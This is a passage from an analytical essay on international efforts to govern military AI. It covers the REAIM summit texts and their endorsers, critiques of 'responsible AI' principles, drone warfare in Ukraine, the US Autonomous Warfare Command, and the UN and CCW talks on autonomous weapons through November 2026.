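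Kamminga agrees with the campaigners that people should draw a line on AI in defence, as a treaty would. He disagrees with them about whether a treaty is achievable and how much it would solve, but he never argued that a ban would be undesirable. He also did not discuss an advantage that a treaty might have by his own reasoning. Each state fears slowing down alone, and a mutual obligation addresses that fear more directly than one government changing its mind.

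### Does "responsible AI" mean anything?

Vincent Boulanin and Dustin Lewis, two researchers on military technology and law, wrote that the concept of responsible AI "appears to be more or less an empty shell". Supporters of a treaty quote the remark, but it weakens both sides' arguments. If the concept has no content, states agreed to nothing by endorsing it, and the Dutch don't have the foundation they hoped to build on.

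Boulanin and Lewis kept the concept and tried to give it content with an idea they call "responsible reliance". People who use an AI tool in war cannot check everything about it, so they have to rely on the engineers who trained it, the officials who tested it and the commander who ordered its use. Responsible use then means that each of these people has done the work the others depend on, and that the state has arrangements to ensure that they do. Under this approach, if a drone misidentifies an ambulance because its training data included no ambulances, investigators would look at the people who chose the data and approved the tests as well as at the operator.

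There is also more agreement than the "empty shell" remark suggests. Liivoja compares seven sets of principles, including those of the United States, Britain, Singapore and NATO, and finds that their headings and much of their substance overlap. But the principles contain vague phrases such as "appropriate human involvement". Liivoja suspects that no more precise wording would be true of all AI systems, because the human involvement needed depends on the system and its surroundings. A missile-defence gun on a ship at sea, for example, needs different rules from software that proposes targets in a city.

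If that is right, better drafting of general principles won't help much, and precision has to come from separate rules for each kind of system. A treaty on autonomous weapons has an advantage here because its subject is narrower, but its supporters also use a vague phrase, "meaningful human control".

### Do the principles add anything to existing law?

Liivoja's comparison only partly supports another complaint, that the principles merely repeat what the law demands or demand even less. The principle of lawfulness does restate existing duties, as a reminder that legal compliance is necessary but not enough. Several others go further than the law. The principles on harm, for example, cover a far wider range of unwanted effects than the legal duty to take precautions in an attack. An AI system that tends to cause friendly fire breaks no rule of the law of armed conflict, but it would fail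 the principle of governability. The British principles even cover the loss of skills among soldiers who leave too much to machines.

The law requires explainability only in part. Soldiers have no legal duty to understand how their weapons work in technical detail, just as a rifleman doesn't have to study the physics of wounds. But they must take constant care to spare civilians, and they can hardly do so without knowing what a system can and can't do.

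Liivoja's more serious criticism is that principles can oversimplify the law. The principle that humans remain responsible is easy to agree on, but it doesn't settle the questions a criminal court faces. The court has to establish who did what, and with what knowledge and intention. A commander may be guilty of her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine concerns authority over people, and GC REAIM warn against stretching it to cover machines.

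The principles also mix legal duties with useful ways of fulfilling them and with common sense. Traceability, for instance, may not be a legal requirement, though it helps investigators after an accident. An official could therefore treat a legal duty as optional because it appears in a voluntary text, or assume that following the list satisfies the law. Liivoja proposes keeping the principles and, if states put them into a new agreement, spelling out what each one means and how it relates to existing law.

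### Four points of disagreement

The Dutch government wants a ban of some kind, and Opinio Juris accepts that political declarations can be good first steps. Much of the dispute is therefore about order and emphasis, though four other disagreements remain.

One question is whether public commitments create accountability. Kamminga thought they arguably do, while Sweijs and Romansky observe that other states have few means of punishing a government that breaks a norm. GC REAIM proposes that armies assess themselves and then review one another, which would at least produce assessments that critics could read. Accountability would be difficult under a treaty too, because an army can update a weapon's software the day after an inspection. But secrecy need not rule out inspections. Britain and Norway have tested ways to verify the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon, and similar compromises may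 be possible for software.

People also disagree about whether the norms will spread beyond allies. *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), from the American think tank CNAS, recommended that Washington work with its closest allies to make the Political Declaration multilateral. Sweijs and Romansky expect some states to follow powerful ones, but they see the exchange of good practice splitting into blocs, with the AUKUS pact between Australia, Britain and the United States on one side and cooperation between China and Russia on the other. If allies use the word "responsible" mainly to set themselves apart from their rivals, the rivals have little reason to adopt it.

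Kamminga largely believed that competition overrides all such commitments as long as governments think only about military advantage. Sweijs and Romansky make the milder claim that it pushes states towards the least demanding agreements. GC REAIM offer a counterexample from the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, because neither wanted an accident at sea to start a war. The example suggests that rivals can agree on how to handle dangers they share. It is much weaker evidence that they would give up a weapon that each hopes will help it win.

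Finally, voluntary norms may lead to binding law or take its place. Liivoja reports that the CCW's experts were considering some of the principles for a new instrument, possibly a binding one, as the Dutch ministers had hoped. Opinio Juris raises the concern that governments will use the principles to avoid binding law. Votes and negotiating positions can show which governments endorse voluntary texts and then resist a treaty, but some of those governments would have resisted one anyway.

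## What has happened since 2023

### How many states endorsed each text

Published counts of the Call to Action's endorsers vary. A Reuters report from the summit, published in the South China Morning Post as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, gave more than 60 countries. The Dutch government's letter to parliament, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), gave more than 50. The Dutch government's official list (2023) has 57 names.

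| Document | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | 57 | yes | yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | yes | no |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | 61 | yes | no |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | no | no |

The figure for the Political Declaration comes from the law firm Akin Gump's notice of the endorsers' first meeting, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). According to the Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), about 30 of the governments present in Seoul did not endorse the Blueprint, although its principles were already the "lowest common denominator". The Carnegie Council also pointed out that Israel, which was using AI in Gaza, had endorsed none of the texts. Israel is not on the 2026 list either.

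The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed the Pathways to Action on the closing day, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. By July, the list of endorsing countries in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45.

The list of endorsing countries changed more than these totals show. Only 33 names appear on both the 2023 and the 2026 lists. Twelve countries are new, and 24 that endorsed the Call are missing. The missing include Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, four of the five countries that decided to leave the landmine ban because of Russia. Finland, the fifth, endorsed the Pathways, and so did Ukraine, which has Russian tanks on its territory. The four absences therefore seem to give only limited support to the critics Kamminga imagined, who had Russian tanks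 at the door, especially since a government can also be absent because it is slow to decide.

### What the 2026 text asks for, and why states held back

The Pathways are more practical than the earlier REAIM texts. The endorsers invite governments, companies and others to write testing requirements into their procurement, keep audit trails, and set up ways to report incidents. Under the Pathways, states should conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, which the Blueprint had only encouraged, and software that supports decisions should not replace human judgement. The endorsers also encourage states to appoint an official such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Some measures are meant to build confidence between states, including visits to each other's facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

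Much of this resembles what Kamminga asked for in 2022, especially the link between testing and procurement. But REAIM kept the verb "invite", and states need to share information about their policies and oversight only "where consistent with national security".

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) also found that the text contains only two of the Global Commission's five core recommendations. It omits the binding agreement on nuclear weapons, the permanent dialogue and the central network of experts. The Dutch defence minister had asked for such a network in a speech at the summit (Brekelmans, 2026, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*). The Pathways instead mention regional centres and "knowledge-sharing hubs", but commit nobody to paying for them. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) had already argued that the Blueprint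 would achieve little without money and institutions.

People close to the summit gave several reasons for the drop in support. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS also cited the fear that Washington would annex Greenland, and a loss of momentum after the organisers missed their original date in late 2025. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

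Afina's explanation matters most for the argument about norms, because if concrete policies put states off, Sweijs and Romansky were right that governments agree most readily to principles nobody can check. The quarrel over Greenland, by contrast, has little to do with AI. It is hard to know how much each reason counted, but the content alone can hardly explain the American absence. Under a previous president, the United States had promoted legal reviews, rigorous testing and training in the Political Declaration.

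Brekelmans gave Reuters another explanation, which is close to Kamminga's. The minister said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" in which they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

Events since 2023 support Kamminga's view of how norms spread more than the Dutch hosts' view. In 2023 the ministers presented the American and Chinese endorsements as a success, but three years later they had neither. The Dutch government still thinks such support is necessary. In *Vragen van de leden Jagtenberg en El Boujdaini* (2026), written answers to two members of parliament, defence minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and colleagues said that new agreements on military AI need the states that develop the most advanced AI. The hosts can reply that 45 governments have accepted a more demanding text, and that three years is a short time for a norm to spread.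 But in the model that Sweijs and Romansky use, other states follow after important ones join, and here the two most important states left.

### Have the principles made anyone answer for their conduct?

Kamminga wrote that publishing principles "arguably" forces a government to report on its progress. The best evidence for this comes from the Netherlands. In December 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a motion asking the government to keep a leading role in the international dialogue on military AI. A year later ministers accounted for their efforts in a five-page letter, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025). Members of parliament asked again in April 2026. Much as Kamminga expected, they could question the government about its ambitions because it had made them public.

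The answers, however, are mostly about diplomacy. They list summits, resolutions and working groups, but mention no system that failed a test or that the ministry decided not to buy. In May 2026, more than three years after the summit in The Hague, the ministers wrote that they were still investigating how the armed forces can verify and validate military AI for safe use. A member of parliament would learn very little from the answers about whether a particular system complies with the principles.

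The Pentagon's June 2022 implementation plan was still a reference point in August 2026. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) lists the plan, extensive testing and formal certification among the foundations of Western military AI. Ruzic thinks the 2026 National Defense Strategy places this system of procurement "under stress without dissolving it". This is one analyst's account of the rules, and the public can't learn from it whether the department follows them.

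In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first and ordered officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. These terms stop a company from setting ethical limits stricter than the law. They do not repeal the Pentagon's five principles, which apply to its own personnel. Kamminga hoped the Pentagon would use its buying power to make companies more careful, but here it used that power to remove restrictions that companies had chosen themselves.

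NATO's principles also remain in place, and the Dutch ministers reaffirmed them in May 2026. The alliance's review board began work in February 2023 on a certification standard for responsible AI. A certificate could provide the pass-or-fail test that Kamminga found missing for explainability, but it would matter only if allies refused to buy systems without one.

The states endorsing the Political Declaration met in March 2024 and planned three working groups. The United States, Canada, Portugal, Austria and Bahrain were to lead them. In December 2025 the Dutch government still counted its defence ministry as a participant and described the Declaration as a channel for exchanging knowledge. The Dutch position is weak evidence of US commitment, and governments can exchange knowledge with one another without disclosing anything to critics.

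Kamminga's answer to the charge of ethics-washing is therefore only partly right. Published commitments have led parliamentarians to ask questions, but the replies contain little information about actual systems.

### Ukraine and the pace of deployment

Brekelmans began the speech in A Coruña by describing Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025, in which 117 drones took off from the roofs of small wooden houses that Ukraine had smuggled into Russia. He said the drones had been trained with AI to recognise strategic bombers, and that they navigated autonomously and identified their targets. The minister called this "remarkable", then warned that entrusting life-or-death decisions to machines without human control is unacceptable.

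Ukraine has endorsed the Pathways, and its use of such drones does not show that it broke them, because the text does not prohibit any type of weapon. Bombers at an air base are also military targets and relatively easy to tell apart from civilian objects. The episode shows how little the principles restrict a state fighting for survival, but a stricter text might well have allowed the same attack.

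By early 2025, Ukraine had also begun using the Bumblebee, a drone that uses AI to guide its final approach to a target. Ruzic reports more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring. Such guidance usually takes over after a pilot has chosen the target, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. If a person chooses the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. The same hardware might later search for targets by itself, and an outside observer would have trouble noticing the change.

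Ruzic compares Western procurement with Russia's development of the Lancet, a loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. When operators report a weakness, the manufacturer's engineers respond within weeks, with minimal ethical oversight. Western programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, which Ruzic blames partly on the West's emphasis on ethical review, testing and certification.

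If Ruzic is right, Kamminga's comparison of the rules to a bicycle brake on a missile is too pessimistic, because the rules do delay weapons. But the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of AI principles. Audits, rigid technical requirements and slow budgets delayed weapons long before 2020, and Ruzic's example of a slow and expensive system, the Reaper drone, is older than any of the principles. Russia's haste has drawbacks too, though secrecy makes its failures hard to count. The Lancet's reported hit rate of 77.7 per cent is Russia's own claim.

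Companies have also bypassed the slow procedures. In July 2025 Ukraine invited foreign manufacturers to test their products at the front, and firms such as Palantir and Quantum Systems prove their systems through Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme, outside Pentagon procurement. This confirms the concern raised in Fontes and Kamminga's 2023 commentary. An American or European review may be thorough and still not cover the place where the software learns. Ruzic wants Western armies to do more such testing, but would keep what the article calls "ethical gating" for rapid prototypes.

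Chinese military writers may see the reviews as a weakness to exploit. Ruzic cites two articles by Wang Ronghui in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, about wearing down an opponent's military, political and economic systems. Ruzic reads Wang as treating the time Western armies spend on human review and certification as an opening for attack. The articles are evidence against the idea that Western principles will set an example for rivals, though they are not official policy. Kamminga had mostly limited that hope to countries that buy Western technology.

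### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is now reorganising its forces around such systems. In July 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to create a manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to its top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is supposed to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each service will set up its own subordinate command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

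Trevithick reported that the command was due to start work in late 2027. Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set deadlines for preparing the command, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The plan makes it clear that the Pentagon is still pursuing autonomy in war, six years after it adopted ethical principles for AI. Those principles were meant to guide its use of AI, not to discourage it. The new command could impose the same tests on every service, or it could push drones into use before testing is finished. Whether the principles shape its work will depend on who may approve a system, what happens after a failed test, and whether anyone can overrule the testers.

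All of these cases fit Kamminga's view that competition sets the pace, but they don't prove it, because nobody can observe how the same war would have gone without the principles. Successful restraint is also hard to see. A ministry that rejects a drone after a bad test has little reason to announce it, while a spectacular attack makes the news.

### From voluntary texts to the United Nations

The Dutch hosts can point to more progress at the UN. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea, the two countries that started REAIM, sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI. It affirms that international law applies to military AI systems from design to disposal. It also asked the Secretary-General for a report, which appeared in June 2025. A second resolution in 2025 called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Both resolutions passed by large majorities, according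 to the Dutch government.

REAIM fairly clearly contributed to the General Assembly resolutions. RSIS describes them as a way of bringing ideas from the summits to a wider group of states, and rejects the suggestion that the UN talks drew support away from A Coruña. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states either, so the ideas have so far moved from one non-binding instrument to another, with more governments taking part.

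Nuclear weapons show how far accepting a principle can be from committing to it. France, Britain and the United States all accepted the Blueprint's sentence on human control in 2024. That November, the American and Chinese presidents also agreed publicly that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, though China had not endorsed the Blueprint. Yet when the General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

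### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW reached their own deadline in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states begin negotiating rules. On 21 November, the conference agreed only that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the rules could be legally binding or optional. Activists accused military powers, including Russia and the United States, of blocking firmer wording, ABC News reported.

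The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions seem fair, since the treaty's supporters got a drafting process with an end date, but the Secretary-General had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026.

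REAIM's influence is much harder to find in this decision. The CCW talks are almost a decade older than the first summit, and the Dutch government told parliament in 2023 that REAIM was not an alternative forum for them. The Netherlands chaired the CCW's group of experts from 2024 to 2026, so some of the same diplomats probably worked on both, but that doesn't show that the summits changed any government's position.

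The summits have not settled the vocabulary either, although their supporters expected them to help countries agree on terms. Sofia Romansky, who drafted the Global Commission's report, still found no common language in October 2026. Soldiers, engineers, lawyers and campaigners each understand "autonomy" differently, to take one example from Romansky (2026), *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*. Romansky also asks defence leaders to pay for shared databases, so she has a reason to stress the gap. Even so, this is an admission from someone who supports the REAIM process.

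The votes and proposals only partly support the fear, raised in the Opinio Juris post, that voluntary principles will replace binding law. Four of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in Geneva (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) had also endorsed the Pathways, so they evidently consider a voluntary text compatible with a treaty. Advocacy groups blame Russia above all for obstructing the talks, but it had joined neither the Call nor the Pathways, so it did not need a voluntary declaration as an excuse. The fear is more plausible for the United States, which promoted voluntary principles for years and which activists now accuse of blocking firmer wording on autonomous weapons. Even if they are right, it might have opposed a treaty anyway.

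In 2022, Kamminga saw no prospect of a credible text on a ban. He has been right so far, though states have now agreed to work on one. Activists cited by ABC News say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in only a few places and are not yet widely used, which leaves some time for rules. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block the result in 2028.
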